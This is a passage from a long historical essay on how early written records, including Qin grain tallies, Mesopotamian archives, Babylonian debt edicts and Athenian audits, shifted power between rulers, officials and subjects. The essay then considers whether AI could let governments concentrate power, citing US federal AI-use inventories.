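Rulers who relied on officials faced a principal-agent problem. Suppose a king (the principal) owns a storehouse three days' journey away and puts a keeper (the agent) in charge of it. Farmers bring in 1,000 sacks of grain at harvest. Over the year the keeper gives 30 labourers one sack a month each, 360 in all, and rats and damp ruin another 20, so 620 should be left. Without records, the keeper can report that only 900 sacks came in and take 100 home. The king can dismiss him on suspicion but cannot tell whether the next keeper is any better.

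Seals are an older check on officials than writing. Around 3000 BCE, people in northern Mesopotamia were managing stores with seals and tokens alone, according to Benati and colleagues. An inspector ties the storehouse door shut, packs clay over the knot and rolls his seal across it. The keeper cannot get in without breaking the clay, and cannot replace the impression without the inspector's seal. But a broken seal shows only that somebody went in, and a keeper who gives out rations every month has to go in anyway. He can also take goods for himself before the inspector arrives.

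Duplicate receipts make it harder to lie about what came in. If each of 20 farmers delivers 50 sacks and gets a receipt, and copies go to the capital, the copies add up to 1,000 and the keeper can no longer report 900. He now needs an accomplice to cheat. A farmer who owes 50 sacks can deliver 40, give the keeper 5 as a bribe, and keep the other 5. If the keeper writes him a receipt for 50, the copy in the capital will also show 50, so comparing the two won't reveal the fraud.

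The king can check grain going out against fixed norms. If each of 30 labourers gets a sack a month, his accountant will question any claim for more than 360 sacks a year. The keeper can still take the difference between what the norms allow and what is actually used or lost. If the accountant accepts 20 sacks of spoilage and only 8 spoil, the keeper gains 12. If he keeps two dead labourers on the ration list, he gains another 24 a year.

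Eventually someone has to measure the grain. The auditor will find 610 sacks instead of 620, because 10 of the sacks on the farmer's receipt never arrived. The accounts already list the dead labourers' 24 sacks as eaten, so he will not notice the deaths unless he counts the labourers too. The keeper may also hide the shortage by borrowing 10 sacks from a neighbour for the day, or split the missing grain with the auditor, whom the king can't watch either.

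These checks don't make theft impossible, but together they force a thief to involve more people, any of whom might report him. They also make the king, who once needed one honest keeper, depend on inspectors, copyists, accountants and auditors, most of whom must be able to read.

### The rules in Qin China

The fullest early evidence for such checks comes from Qin, a kingdom that had conquered the rest of China by 221 BCE and collapsed in 207. In 1975 archaeologists found copies of its laws on bamboo strips in a grave at Shuihudi, in central China. Between 2002 and 2005, others recovered more than 38,000 pieces of wood at Liye, further south, most of them from an old well. The nearly half that have writing on them seem to be the discarded files of Qianling, a county on the newly conquered frontier, from 222 to 208 BCE. With both finds, historians can compare Qin's laws with what one county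 did.

Sixty of the Shuihudi strips make up a Statute on Checking, which Hubei Provincial Museum's *XiaoLü (Statute on Checking), Shuihudi Qin Manuscripts* (2026) describes as detailed rules for verifying the accounts of county and central offices. *State Control of Bureaucrats under the Qin* (Yates, 1995) explains that the penalties rose with the size of the error. If an audit found a mistake worth less than 220 cash (bronze coins), the head of the office was reprimanded. He was fined one shield for a mistake of 220 to 2,200 cash, and a suit of armour for anything larger. A second, stricter scale may have applied to officials directly in charge of stores. The fine was a shield for anything above 22 cash, and above 660 it was a suit of armour and the official had to make good the loss. The difference makes sense if the law treated a gap in the stores as possible theft and a gap in the accounts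 as more likely an arithmetic error.

When a Qin granary issued grain, officials recorded it on a strip of wood about 37 centimetres long, cut notches in the side to show the amount, and divided the strip into two or three matching pieces for the parties involved. According to Staack (2023), in *The pragmatics of standardization*, these tallies usually recorded the grain store, the amount, the date, the officials who issued the grain (normally three), the recipient, a supervisor and the person who drew up the tally. To record grain that he had never issued, a keeper would have had to involve some of his colleagues or forge their part in the record. A statute also required officials to mix good grain with bad when they issued it, which would have made it harder to feed labourers the worst and keep the best.

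The central government also used a matching object, a bronze tally in the shape of a tiger, to control its armies. A commander held one half and could begin operations only when the government sent him the other half and the two fit together.

Officials also recorded households and fields. In 231 BCE the king of Qin ordered adult men to register their ages. *The Basic Unit of an Empire*, a study of the household system, finds that only the district offices, one level below the county, handled the original registers, and treats this as the main reason districts mattered so much. If a district official left a household off, the county would probably have had to send someone to the village to find out.

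Harvest taxes left local officials similar discretion. Archaeology's *Flexible Tax Brackets* describes the historian Zhenhong Yang's study of nearly 100 strips from Qin and the Han dynasty that followed it. Officials inspected all of a village's fields, exempted those that had failed, sampled the others to estimate their yield, and worked out what each household owed. Yang thinks the procedure was meant to be fair and to reduce corruption. It may have done so where somebody checked the inspectors, but officials who decided which fields had failed could also take bribes for exemptions.

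### What one county did

Some of the rules at Qianling were neither followed nor enforced. Staack compared 25 reports from the county's lower offices with an ordinance on the layout of documents. A tablet with three columns of writing, for example, had to be about 3.5 centimetres wide, and the law tolerated an error of about 2 millimetres. All 25 tablets missed their required width by more than that, and were generally too narrow. The fine was two suits of armour, twice what the head of an office owed for an accounting error above 2,200 cash. On Staack's reading, the officials responsible for all 25 reports should have paid it.

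Some scholars think the ordinance covered only documents for the imperial court, in which case the officials broke no rule. Staack thinks the ordinance applied more widely and that officials ignored it because narrow tablets saved wood and were still easy to read. Nobody could punish them unless somebody reported them, and the county was always short of qualified staff, who had more urgent work than measuring tablets.

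Tablets of the wrong width are weak evidence that Qin failed to control its officials, though, because an official could not use a tablet's width to hide anything from an auditor. The grain tallies are a better test, because a missing name or amount could have concealed a theft. Scribes were fairly consistent about what they recorded on the tallies, although they put it in different orders. This shows that they followed the procedure, but not that the grain in the store matched the tallies.

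The files also include attempts to hold officials to account. *Categorizing Laborers* (Ma 2021) examines a case from 213 BCE, nine years after Qin set up the county. Yan, the official in charge of convict labour, and some of his colleagues faced punishment for breaking a policy that required them to put convicts to work in the fields. The county's assistant magistrate had proposed a penalty, and the governor's office above the county was pursuing the matter. The case is some evidence that supervision worked, since superiors found out and acted, but the convicts had still not done the farm work. We also cannot tell from such a case how many other officials broke the rules without being caught.

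Late replies were common enough that a Qin statute required officials to follow up on them. Routine business could still move quickly. Tong (2023), in *Appendices for State Power and Governance in Early Imperial China*, lists 47 documents that the county sent to other offices. The county held 44 of them for three days or less, but a document about a debt, sent by the county's own treasury, took 207 days.

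The heads of districts and granaries changed often. In a single year, around 216 BCE, Tong's tables list eight heads for the district of Qiling, all of them "acting", and four for the county granary. Some of the same names appear at several offices, so the county may have been moving a few men around. Someone who runs a granary for two months has little time to collude with the storekeeper or to learn how much grain normally spoils, so he may have to believe whatever his clerks tell him about losses.

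Historians disagree about how well the whole system worked. *Knowledge Production in China's Early Empires* (2023) argues that Qin and the early Han could hold such large areas because they gathered information effectively. Tong, in *State Power and Governance in Early Imperial China*, argues that reforms that should have strengthened Qin made its local governments work worse and contributed to the military defeats that destroyed it. Both could be right about different places, since older Qin territory may have been easier to run than a remote, recently conquered county like Qianling. The empire's quick collapse is not strong evidence against its paperwork, because later dynasties kept the basic model and some lasted for centuries.

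### Scribes and governors

A ruler who checks officials through records has to trust whoever writes them. In Mesopotamia before about 2000 BCE, only people in the palace bureaucracy could read, according to Benati and colleagues, and only scribes with years of training could write. Kings could not necessarily do either. In one hymn King Shulgi of Ur boasts of having learned to write as a boy, which suggests that not every king could.

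Scribes therefore had some control over what a ruler knew. They could leave an awkward detail out of a summary, or record an absent labourer as sick, which at Umma reduced the foreman's deficit. Their superiors would not have noticed without checking the original tablets or questioning the people involved.

This gave individual scribes the power to mislead, which is much less than the power to govern. The palace probably paid for their training and employed most of them, so a scribe who lost its favour had few other people to write for. That changed somewhat after about 2000 BCE, when merchants and others outside the elite began to keep their own archives.

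Governors had more bargaining power because they controlled land and men as well as information. Benati and colleagues note that local elites in Mesopotamia kept a great deal of power, and they quote Jursa and Moreno García's judgement that controlling governors was "a huge problem". Qin had the same problem before it unified China. In a note on events of 257 BCE, Yates mentions that Wang Ji, the king's appointed governor of the Hedong region, sent in no reports for three years. His superiors could hardly have missed this, but missing reports could only alert them to a problem, and someone still needed the power to remove him.

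### How centralised were the early states?

These limits have led some historians to doubt that the first states were as powerful as their records suggest. Seth Richardson argued in 2012 that early Mesopotamian states were "presumptive". On his account, kings claimed much more authority over land, people and law than they could enforce, and hoped to acquire the rest.

Richardson's argument is most convincing for royal inscriptions and laws, whose writers wanted to impress. It is less convincing for everyday accounts, because a scribe at Umma who noted that 72 men had turned up and 3 were sick had little reason to glorify the king. But accounts can still mislead historians who mistake what one institution managed for the whole of society.

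Many historians once believed that temples owned all the land in the Mesopotamian cities of the third millennium BCE, largely because they generalised from the archive of one temple household. Later research has seriously undermined this idea. Wang (2019), in *State and Empire in Early Mesopotamia*, sides with scholars who doubt that these cities were states and see them as clusters of households, of which the palace and the temples were simply the largest.

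Wang also criticises an influential theory from the 1970s that treated the state as a system for processing information. The archaeologists Henry Wright and Gregory Johnson inferred levels of administration from how settlements ranked by size, and took the bevelled-rim bowls as a sign that central offices were feeding workers. Other archaeologists think people baked bread in the bowls. If so, finding thousands of them does not by itself show that anyone handed out rations. More fundamentally, Wang objects that the theory equates the first states with the appearance of an administrative apparatus, and defines that apparatus rather artificially.

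The Third Dynasty of Ur is the hardest case for the sceptics, because its officials tracked sheep and worker-days in detail. But Steven Garfinkle, a historian of the period, has argued that its kings governed largely through the households of powerful local families. Dahl's work on the province of Umma supports this by showing that three brothers held the governorship one after another. The king's accountants could check what the province delivered, but he could not necessarily govern it easily without the family. The kings probably knew a lot about the goods and labour that institutions handled, and much less about everything else.

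### Who gained?

Written checks probably did shift some power from storekeepers to rulers. A Qin granary official had to account for his stock in front of colleagues and faced a scale of fines. A keeper whose stock was not recorded would have been much freer. The size of the shift is unknown because there are no figures for how much officials stole before and after these checks were introduced.

Written records helped rulers catch and replace individual officials, but also made rulers more dependent on literate officials as a group, at least until AI systems could do the officials' work. A government that ran on tallies and registers needed many people to cooperate, which worked against the concentration of power. So writing seems to have increased what rulers could do more clearly than it reduced the number of people they needed.

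People who could neither read the records nor hire someone who could were the most likely to have lost out. When an official's written figure differed from a farmer's memory, the official and the ruler had a document and the farmer had none. Qin's tallies may have been a partial exception, because a person who couldn't read could still count the notches and compare them with the grain. The surviving pieces at Liye seem to be the county's own copies, so it is unclear how often recipients used theirs in a dispute.

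There is little sign that writing helped single rulers push aside other powerful people. In Stasavage's worldwide sample, societies with writing were just as likely to govern through councils as societies without it. The sample is mostly modern, so it is a poor guide to the first kings, but it shows that councils could survive alongside written administration.

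## When the ruled used, evaded or destroyed the records

Rulers benefit most from records when only their officials can write them. In Mesopotamia this became less true after about 2000 BCE. Westbrook (2005), in *Law in the Ancient World*, counts about 500 surviving legal records from the period of the kings of Ur and 7,000 from the Old Babylonian period, the four centuries or so that followed. That is more than three times as many per century, although some of the increase may only reflect where people have dug. Many of the later records are loans, sales, marriages and adoptions between private people.

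### What the merchants of Kanesh gained

The largest group of early private archives comes from Kanesh in central Turkey, where merchants from Assur, a city on the Tigris, had settled by the nineteenth century BCE. Michel (2018), in *Constitution, Contents, Filing and Use of Private Archives*, puts the number of tablets from the site at 22,500, nearly all from houses in the merchants' district. Excavators found only about 40 on the mound where the local rulers had their palaces, and those rulers may never have kept written archives.

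Writing let the merchants do business with people they rarely saw. A donkey caravan took about six weeks to travel from Assur to Kanesh. One merchant, Aššur-taklāku, wrote 72 of the letters in his family's archive and received another 72. He was the creditor in 48 of the archive's loan contracts.

A loan contract was a small clay tablet inside a clay envelope. The scribe normally wrote the same text on both, and the parties and witnesses rolled their seals over the envelope. Anyone could read the terms without opening it. The tablet inside was kept safe from tampering in case of a dispute, because nobody could reach it without breaking the seals. Once somebody opened the envelope, the contract lost its legal force.

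The creditor kept the tablet recording the debt until the debtor repaid him, then handed it over for the debtor to "kill", as the merchants put it, usually by destroying it. A house buyer kept the contract as proof of ownership and passed it on to the next buyer. When Šalimma bought a house for two and a half minas of silver (about 1.25 kilograms), the sellers also gave her an older contract with the seal of the Anatolian who had owned the house before them.

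Women also used these records. Michel's *Women of Aššur and Kaneš* describes them as parties to loans, purchases, wills and divorces. Wives also looked after their husbands' archives. One merchant asked his wife and a colleague to find a particular tablet, wrap it in leather, seal it and send it to him. The bride or her family kept the marriage contract sealed by the groom and could produce it if he broke his word.

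None of this protected people who lost control of their tablets. In one lawsuit a man accused another of entering his house while the owner was away and taking two boxes of tablets. Unbaked clay was also easy to alter once the envelope was off. Another merchant told a colleague to wet a loan tablet and rub out the line stating in whose name the silver was borrowed. He may have been correcting a mistake, but the same method could be used for fraud.

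The merchants were also unusual subjects. Michel describes Assur as a city-state dominated by an oligarchy of merchants, so many of these letter-writers belonged to its ruling class or worked for people who did. Their archives show that writing could be very useful outside a palace, but it mostly benefited people with silver to lend. A borrower usually had no tablet of his own until he had repaid his debt. Writing had taken well over a thousand years to spread even this far, much longer than AI took to reach the public.

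### Hammurabi's laws and a pledged field

Borrowers might have done better if they could appeal to a written law. Hammurabi, king of Babylon, had about 280 rulings carved on stone around 1760 BCE and set up copies in several cities. In the epilogue, he invited anyone who had suffered an injustice to have the text read aloud and learn what they were owed.

A case from the reign of Hammurabi's son Samsu-iluna should have been ideal for this. Sherum-ili borrowed a few shekels of silver at 20% interest and pledged his field as security, and the creditor then took the whole harvest. Hammurabi's laws deal with almost exactly this situation. They let the lender take enough of the crop to cover the loan, the interest and the cost of cultivation, and the rest belongs to the owner of the field.

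Suppose the loan was 5 shekels, the harvest was worth 12, and cultivation cost 3. The lender could keep 9 shekels' worth of barley (5 for the loan, 1 in interest, and 3 for cultivation), and Sherum-ili would get the other 3. A shekel was a decent monthly wage, so Sherum-ili had about three months' pay at stake.

But the patron who wrote to the creditor for Sherum-ili never mentioned the law. He cited Samsu-iluna's new decree cancelling such debts and demanded that the creditor return all the barley. This was typical, according to Veenhof's *Law and Trade in Ancient Mesopotamia and Anatolia* (2020). Letter writers of the period regularly appealed to royal decrees, but neither their letters nor the hundreds of known court records contain an appeal to Hammurabi's laws.

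Hammurabi's stone is much weaker evidence that written law limited power than its fame suggests. Scholars still disagree about what its laws were for. They may have been partly legal scholarship and partly a monument to a just king, in which case judges had no duty to follow them. The laws do contain protections. For example, if a borrower repaid silver in barley, the lender had to keep to the 20% rate for silver or forfeit the whole loan. But no surviving case shows a subject using the text to restrain an official, let alone the king.

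### The edict of Ammi-saduqa

The decrees had more effect. The best preserved was issued by Ammi-saduqa, Hammurabi's great-great-grandson, who became king around 1646 BCE. Like earlier kings, he announced that he had "established equity for the land" and cancelled certain existing debts. The table below summarises four of the clauses Westbrook translates.

| Situation | Result under the edict |
|---|---|
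| Someone lent barley or silver at interest and had a tablet drawn up | The tablet "is broken", and the lender may not collect |
| Someone received barley, silver or goods as a purchase price, or for a business journey, partnership or trading venture | The tablet stands, and the person must pay |
| A lender at interest kept the tablet and claimed that the loan was for trade | If the borrower's witnesses prove otherwise, the lender pays six times the amount or dies |
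| A free person from one of seven named places had sold or pledged himself, his wife or his children for debt | They go free |

Most of the cancelled loans were probably to people who needed food or had fallen behind after a bad harvest. Merchants' loans were different because the lender shared the risk. Observatory's *Debt Forgiveness in the Bronze Age* explains that a trader owed nothing if robbers took his caravan through no fault of his own. If the king had cancelled these debts too, investors would have had good reason to stop funding trade.

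The stated purpose of a loan therefore mattered more than the amount on the tablet. A farmer who owed 10 shekels "at interest" was freed from the debt, but one who owed 10 shekels "for a partnership" had to pay. This gave lenders a reason to write "for a partnership", or to claim that they had. Because the lender had the tablet, the edict's third clause let the borrower bring people who remembered its wording to testify before a god, and their testimony could defeat the lender's claim.

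The cancellation applied only to debts that already existed, so a borrower could use an old contract date to escape a debt. To keep new loans enforceable, some lenders had scribes write in the contract that it was made "after the decree".

Kings could also undo sales. Moore (2020), in *Redemption in the Old Babylonian Period*, identifies a tablet from the kingdom of Larsa as the first known edict of this kind, issued by King Rim-Sin, a rival of Hammurabi. Anyone who had bought a house, orchard or riverside field had to give it back, but a buyer who had built on a ruined plot he bought could provide another ruined plot instead. The tablet's first editor thought it was a school text, and Moore allows that it might be a close copy of an edict. The surviving text of Ammi-saduqa's edict has no clause about land, but court records show that Babylonian kings ordered such returns too.

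A petition from the city of Sippar shows how this could go wrong. After a king proclaimed equity there, judges examined people's purchase documents and broke the ones the decree had cancelled. The petitioner, who had apparently bought a house, took his tablets to the assembly. Three officials read and sealed them, then sent them to Shalim-tehushu, the "overseer of barbers", who broke them at his lodgings without a hearing. The petitioner gathered the pieces and showed them to the three officials, who asked what they could say to the overseer of barbers. He then appealed to the king to show all Sippar that the strong could not oppress the weak.

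He may have been right that the decree didn't apply to his house, but without the tablets he would have struggled to prove it. In his complaint he called himself weak, although he could afford to buy a house and the measure was meant to help people who had been forced to sell theirs.

### Whom the edicts helped

Kings had selfish reasons to cancel debts. At 20% a year, interest alone equals the original loan after five years, and a farmer who could not pay might lose his land or his freedom to a creditor. The king then lost a taxpayer and a soldier. The economist Michael Hudson, writing for the Biblical Archaeology Society, calls debt cancellation essential to strong government in the ancient Near East. Kings often proclaimed it when they came to the throne or just after conquering a city, when they most needed to be popular.

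In the same edicts, the kings also gave up arrears owed to the palace, though Veenhof points out that the palace could never have collected many of them. He doesn't think the king's interest is a reason to be cynical, because a measure can help both the palace and the poor.

That seems right, but the edicts moved power from wealthy lenders to the king as well as to debtors. A debtor whose family came home from a creditor's house had gained a great deal. The creditor had lost, and the king had shown that he could cancel a private contract by proclamation. The edicts protected debtors from creditors but not from the king, because he decided when to issue one. A farmer whose debt fell due in the wrong year had no claim to relief.

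### Accounts on stone at Athens

Athens went further, because its citizens could use records against the people who governed them. From 454 BCE the Athenians carved yearly lists of the share of each allied city's tribute that went to the goddess Athena, which was one sixtieth. A citizen who saw 300 drachmas beside a city's name could work out that it had paid 18,000. The overseers of the Parthenon's construction also had their yearly accounts cut in stone.

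Athens also audited its officials. *The Constitution of the Athenians*, written in Aristotle's school in the fourth century BCE, describes how officials had to submit their accounts at the end of their term to ten auditors chosen by lot. The auditors brought the cases before a court of ordinary citizens, and an official convicted of embezzlement paid ten times what he had stolen. For three days afterwards, any citizen could bring a further charge. Athenian officials answered to people they had recently governed, while Qin's officials, who also faced audits and fines, answered to their superiors.

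It is less clear how many citizens read the stones. The historian William Harris estimated in 1989 that only 5 to 10% of the population could read. The first block of tribute lists stood more than three and a half metres high, so its top lines were hard to read. The accounts give totals without the receipts behind them. Some historians think the inscriptions were mainly meant to honour the gods and the city. But a prosecutor needed only one person who could read, and an official could not know in advance who would check.

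Athens was already a democracy when it began carving these lists, so they can't be the reason its citizens had power, though they probably helped citizens keep it. Women, slaves and resident foreigners had no vote, and the allied cities had no say in how Athens spent most of their money. For them, the tribute lists were more like the debt lists at Pylos.

### Flight and concealment

Most people under early states had no court where they could challenge a record, but some could avoid being recorded. Scott argues in *Against the Grain* that early states had to hold much of their population by force, and that many people may have stayed outside them, or fled them, because life was better outside. He presents this as a provocation, not a finding. Records of runaways from Umma and the Egyptian list of fugitives at least show that flight was common enough for officials to track it.

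Some merchants of Kanesh smuggled goods along a back road to avoid the taxes they owed to the Anatolian rulers whose lands they crossed. In one letter, the writer warned a colleague that the palace had caught a smuggled shipment and jailed Pushu-ken, the merchant who was to receive it. The local queen had written to other towns about the smuggling and posted lookouts, so the writer begged the colleague not to try the back road. Here private writing helped people evade a state that may not have kept written records at all.

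Wealthy Athenians hid their money from their fellow citizens. The city expected its richest men to pay for warships and festivals, but had no reliable list of what they owned. Athenians called land "visible" property, and cash and loans "invisible". Instead of keeping a register of wealth, Athens set rich men against each other, relying on what they knew of each other's property. A man chosen to pay could name someone he thought was richer, who then had to take over the duty or agree to exchange all his property for the challenger's.

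Benati and colleagues suggest that people probably resisted early writing by withholding what they knew, as people do with newer technology. They suspect that such resistance had little effect in Mesopotamia because writing began inside the state and was easy to control from the centre, but nobody has tested this idea.

### Burning the records

People who could neither challenge a record nor escape it sometimes destroyed it. During Jerusalem's revolt against Rome in 66 CE, rebels burned the public archive. The historian Josephus, who lived through the revolt, wrote that they wanted to destroy the moneylenders' contracts to win over debtors. He came to despise the rebels and may have misrepresented their motive, but it is hard to think of another reason to burn an archive of debts.

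During the English revolt of 1381, rebels across the south-east burned the rolls of manorial courts, in which lords recorded who was unfree and what labour and payments each tenant owed. But people also turned to old documents to defend themselves against their lords. Four years earlier, some forty villages in southern England had paid for official extracts from Domesday Book, the royal survey of 1086, hoping to prove that they did not owe the labour their lords demanded. The king's council decided that the extracts did not prove this. At St Albans in 1381, the townspeople burned the abbey's documents but also demanded that the abbot hand over an ancient charter of their liberties, though the charter probably never existed.

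The rebels also got charters from Richard II that freed the serfs of whole counties. His clerks spent a day or more writing them, and many rebels went home with the charters. Less than three weeks later, as the revolt collapsed, Richard revoked them all. Lords soon had new rolls drawn up. They must have lost some claims in the fires that nobody could reconstruct, but tenants still owed labour to lords who could enforce it.

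In France, by contrast, the peasants won. In the summer of 1789, they broke into country houses and burned the registers of what they owed. Within weeks the National Assembly declared the feudal system abolished, though it kept many payments in place until peasants could buy them out. In July 1793 the revolutionary government cancelled these payments too, without compensation, and ordered the remaining documents burned. The fires put pressure on the Assembly, but the peasants won because the law changed and the old lords lost the power to restore the old one.

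The trouble rebels took to attack records is some of the best evidence that written obligations were harder to escape than remembered ones. But the aftermath in England suggests that the power to write new records mattered more than the existing records did.

### Did hill peoples give up writing?

Scott makes a much bolder claim about evasion in *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009), his book on upland Southeast Asia. Farah Adeed and Muhammad Zubair Abbasi summarise the claim in an essay on AI and writing for the Pakistani newspaper Dawn (2026). On Scott's account, peoples such as the Akha, Hmong, Karen and Lahu lived near literate lowland kingdoms for two thousand years. He suggests that many of them had once known writing and gave it up to avoid being counted, taxed and conscripted. The Akha remember an ancestral oppressor chiefly for his yearly census. Without written histories, a group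 could change its account of its ancestry when it needed new allies.

This is partly plausible, since a community that kept no lists gave a tax collector less information, and the Akha evidently remembered what a census was for. But people can resent a census and still keep their own script.

The evidence that people gave up writing to escape rulers is mostly legend. In one Akha story, hungry ancestors ate the buffalo hides on which their writing was kept. Several neighbouring peoples tell similar stories about a lost or eaten book. These stories may preserve a memory of literacy, or people may have made them up to explain why their neighbours had books and they did not. The stories also tend to treat the loss as a misfortune, but people would probably not remember a successful escape that way. In 1959 Shong Lue Yang, a Hmong farmer in Laos who is said to have been unable to read, created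 a script for his language, and his followers treated it as sacred.

In 2010 the historian Victor Lieberman raised a broader objection, arguing that Burmese sources contain little evidence of lowlanders fleeing to the hills in large numbers, and that people escaping royal service more often found a protector elsewhere in the lowlands. If he is right, many hill peoples may never have been literate. Refusing to adopt a neighbour's script could still have been a political choice, but that claim is weaker than Scott's and even harder to prove.

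### Writing and councils

In Stasavage's worldwide sample, societies with writing had governing councils just as often as societies without it. If writing generally helped rulers escape control, councils should have been less common where writing existed.

But that comparison could easily miss a moderate effect of writing on councils, whether it made them rarer or more common. Opie and Atkinson counted 37 societies with writing among the 174 they took from the same sample. If about half of those 37 had councils, chance alone could move that share by 16 percentage points either way.

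Writing could also have opposite effects that cancel out, letting a king manage without his council but also helping councils run large territories and check their officials. A society counts as having a council whether the members can overrule the king or only advise him. If a king started using written reports to make decisions before the council met, the council would lose most of its power but still be counted.

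Assur is a useful early case because its records are so full. Its king shared power with a city assembly and sent letters to a separate assembly of merchants at Kanesh. The king and the merchants both made heavy use of writing. The king's surviving letters often come from merchants' houses, because they contained verdicts the merchants wanted to keep.

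## The argument from writing to AI, and what AI lets governments know about people

Early records helped rulers claim grain and labour from people they had never met. But the same rulers came to depend on scribes, and merchants, debtors and citizens eventually found their own uses for writing. The worry about AI is that it could give rulers the advantages of records without these drawbacks. Step by step, the argument is:

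1. Written records made people and goods cheaper to know about and to direct.
2. The people already in command gained the most from this.
3. AI lowers the same costs much further.
4. The old limits on rulers will not hold. Those limits were officials who could disobey, the rulers' need for their subjects' work, and the subjects' own use of writing.
5. AI could therefore concentrate power.

The evidence for the first step is fairly good, mainly because of the tablets from Pylos and Umma. The second is less secure. Palaces and temples had writing first, but merchants at Kanesh and citizens at Athens later gained from it too.

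The first three steps would show only that governments can do more, as the canal town could once it had a list of its grain. The argument also needs the fourth step, because power concentrates only when fewer people have to cooperate. The history makes the argument more plausible but is not essential to it, because AI could remove the old limits even if writing had never helped rulers.

### Comparisons with writing and bureaucracy

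The historian Yuval Noah Harari makes one of the best-known comparisons between early writing and AI in *Nexus* (2024). He treats clay tablets, holy books and printing presses as links in networks of people. On his account, documents could create what they described. An Assyrian loan tablet created the debt, so merchants had to "kill" the tablet to cancel the debt. Archives also gave power to the officials who knew how to use them. Harari thinks AI differs from every earlier information technology because it can make decisions and produce new ideas by itself.

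Harari is especially concerned about surveillance. Communist Romania's secret police had some 40,000 agents and 400,000 informers, but they still could not follow more than 20 million people all day or study everything they collected. Computers could do both, so Harari concludes that AI could make total surveillance possible for the first time. He doesn't think this would necessarily make dictators safe. A dictator who relied on such a system might end up under its control, since it would have only one person to manipulate.

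In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) compare large models with writing, print, markets, bureaucracies and representative democracy. All of these help people use information that others have gathered. A price, for example, lets a baker respond to a bad harvest without knowing where it failed. Farrell and colleagues think large models are likely to have profound effects for good and ill, but they don't predict that power will concentrate. They point out that people tempered the earlier technologies through long, deliberate effort to build institutions, such as libel laws for print.

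They also disagree with Harari by denying that large models are intelligent agents. That part of the paper has dated quickly, since AI systems now carry out long tasks with little supervision. The comparison with bureaucracy still holds, because a bureaucracy also gets a lot done without being a person. But if Harari is right that AI can replace the people who make decisions, the history of writing probably understates what AI could do for a ruler.

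In *AI as Governance*, the political scientist Henry Farrell writes that AI may change how markets, bureaucracies and democracies work, or may itself become a form of governance. Other comparisons between AI and writing have little to do with power. *AI's Euclid's Elements Moment* (Fang, Tao and Li, 2025) likens the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, which stored specialists' knowledge as explicit rules, to cuneiform record-keeping, but the paper is about how AI develops rather than who controls it.

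### What a summary leaves out

Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi develop the comparison in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI a social technology, meaning a systematic way of reorganising relations between people. Nobody can deal with millions of people in full detail, so every large organisation works from summaries, which Farrell and Shalizi call coarse-grainings. Every summary loses information, and the loss can benefit some people at the expense of others.

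One of their examples, taken from the historian William Cronon, is the grain market of nineteenth-century Chicago. Buyers wanted to purchase grain without inspecting it, so the market sorted it into a few grades. Suppose the top grade allows up to 2% dirt and sells for a dollar a bushel, while anything dirtier sells for 80 cents. One farmer brings 1,000 bushels with 1% dirt, and another brings 1,000 with 3%. The owner of the grain elevator pays them $1,000 and $800, mixes the two loads, and now has 2,000 bushels with 2% dirt, which sell for $2,000. The owner makes $200 from a difference the grades ignored. Many farmers felt the elevator owners were robbing them, but they found it hard to organise against a scheme that looked purely technical.

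Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, also summarise, by reducing an enormous body of text to statistical patterns. Farrell and Shalizi identify two weaknesses in the result. A model trained to do well on average does worse in rare cases, which often involve people from small groups or in unusual circumstances. It is also very hard to know which details a model ignored when it processed a file, whereas a Chicago farmer could at least find out what the grades were. Officials therefore can't easily correct for the missing details.

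The first weakness is more serious in some models than in others, and newer models handle unfamiliar problems far better than those of a few years ago. But even a perfect reader cannot recover details that nobody wrote down, such as whether a Mesopotamian baker made the loaves a little small.

Farrell and Shalizi make a "hesitant bet" that a bureaucracy using these models will be harder to control than critics fear and supporters hope. They also say that no one really knows whether powerful AI will make societies much more vulnerable to authoritarian rule.

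### What AI adds to a file

For decades, government computers worked best with information in fixed fields, such as a name, a date of birth or an amount of money. A social worker's notes, a recorded phone call or a photograph of a crowd was of little use until somebody had time to go through it. AI systems can now process all of these, which makes it much cheaper to find out what they contain.

Suppose an agency holds 10 million letters from the public. A clerk who reads 100 a day for 250 days a year would need 400 years to finish. Hiring 400 clerks for a year at $50,000 each would cost $20 million. If an AI system can read a letter for one cent, the same job costs $100,000. The agency could have read the letters before AI, but it would rarely have been worth the money.

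American officials already use AI in this way. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that the federal agency responsible for children and families has two AI tools for finding job descriptions and grants that conflict with President Trump's orders against diversity programmes. In *AI in Government* (2025), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders describe a tool from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the group Trump set up in 2025 to cut and modernise the government. DOGE planned to use it to eliminate about half of nearly 200,000 federal rules.

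AI can also connect files that nobody designed to fit together. One office may have a woman's maiden name and an old address, another her married name and phone number, and a third only a description of her in a letter. Farrell and Shalizi imagine papers from a field office in Nebraska becoming valuable once somebody combines them with figures from Florida and national data from Washington. They call the result a "cockeyed synopticon" because officials could draw on almost everything the government had on file, but every piece would be a partial summary and some connections would be wrong.

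Finally, AI lets a central office deal with people individually. Palace officials at Pylos knew what each district owed, but somebody local had to decide which households gave a hide. An AI system could assess every household, write to each one, read the replies and adjust the bills. Officials would then know about individuals the kind of thing that the palace knew only about districts.

### Counting the US government's uses of AI

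The US government publishes a detailed list of its AI uses. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, released the latest version on the code-sharing site GitHub in April 2026. It has 3,611 entries, of which 1,818 were in operation or on trial, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* (2026). Agencies classed 445 as high-impact, meaning they can shape a decision with legal or other serious consequences for someone. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported 215 of these, the Justice Department 114 and the Department of Homeland Security 55.

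Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts growth in the number of AI uses since the previous year at 69%. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) puts it at 105%, because it starts from a lower count for 2024. Some of the increase comes from changes in reporting. NASA's reported count rose from 18 to 425, which the agency attributed to including research projects it had previously left out. Without NASA, growth on Brookings' figures would be about 50%.

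Many of the uses have little to do with watching people. Science was the most common category, followed by office administration. But 170 of the Justice Department's entries and 86 of Homeland Security's support law enforcement.

The list also omits some of the uses that matter most for this argument, including those of the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and DOGE. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) says that agencies need not list most uses of ordinary commercial products individually, although they must still certify that such uses exist. An OMB official told a conference that more than three quarters of the major agencies had given a chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. The number of entries is therefore a poor measure of how much work AI does, and an even worse measure of how much the government knows.

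### Joining up the government's files

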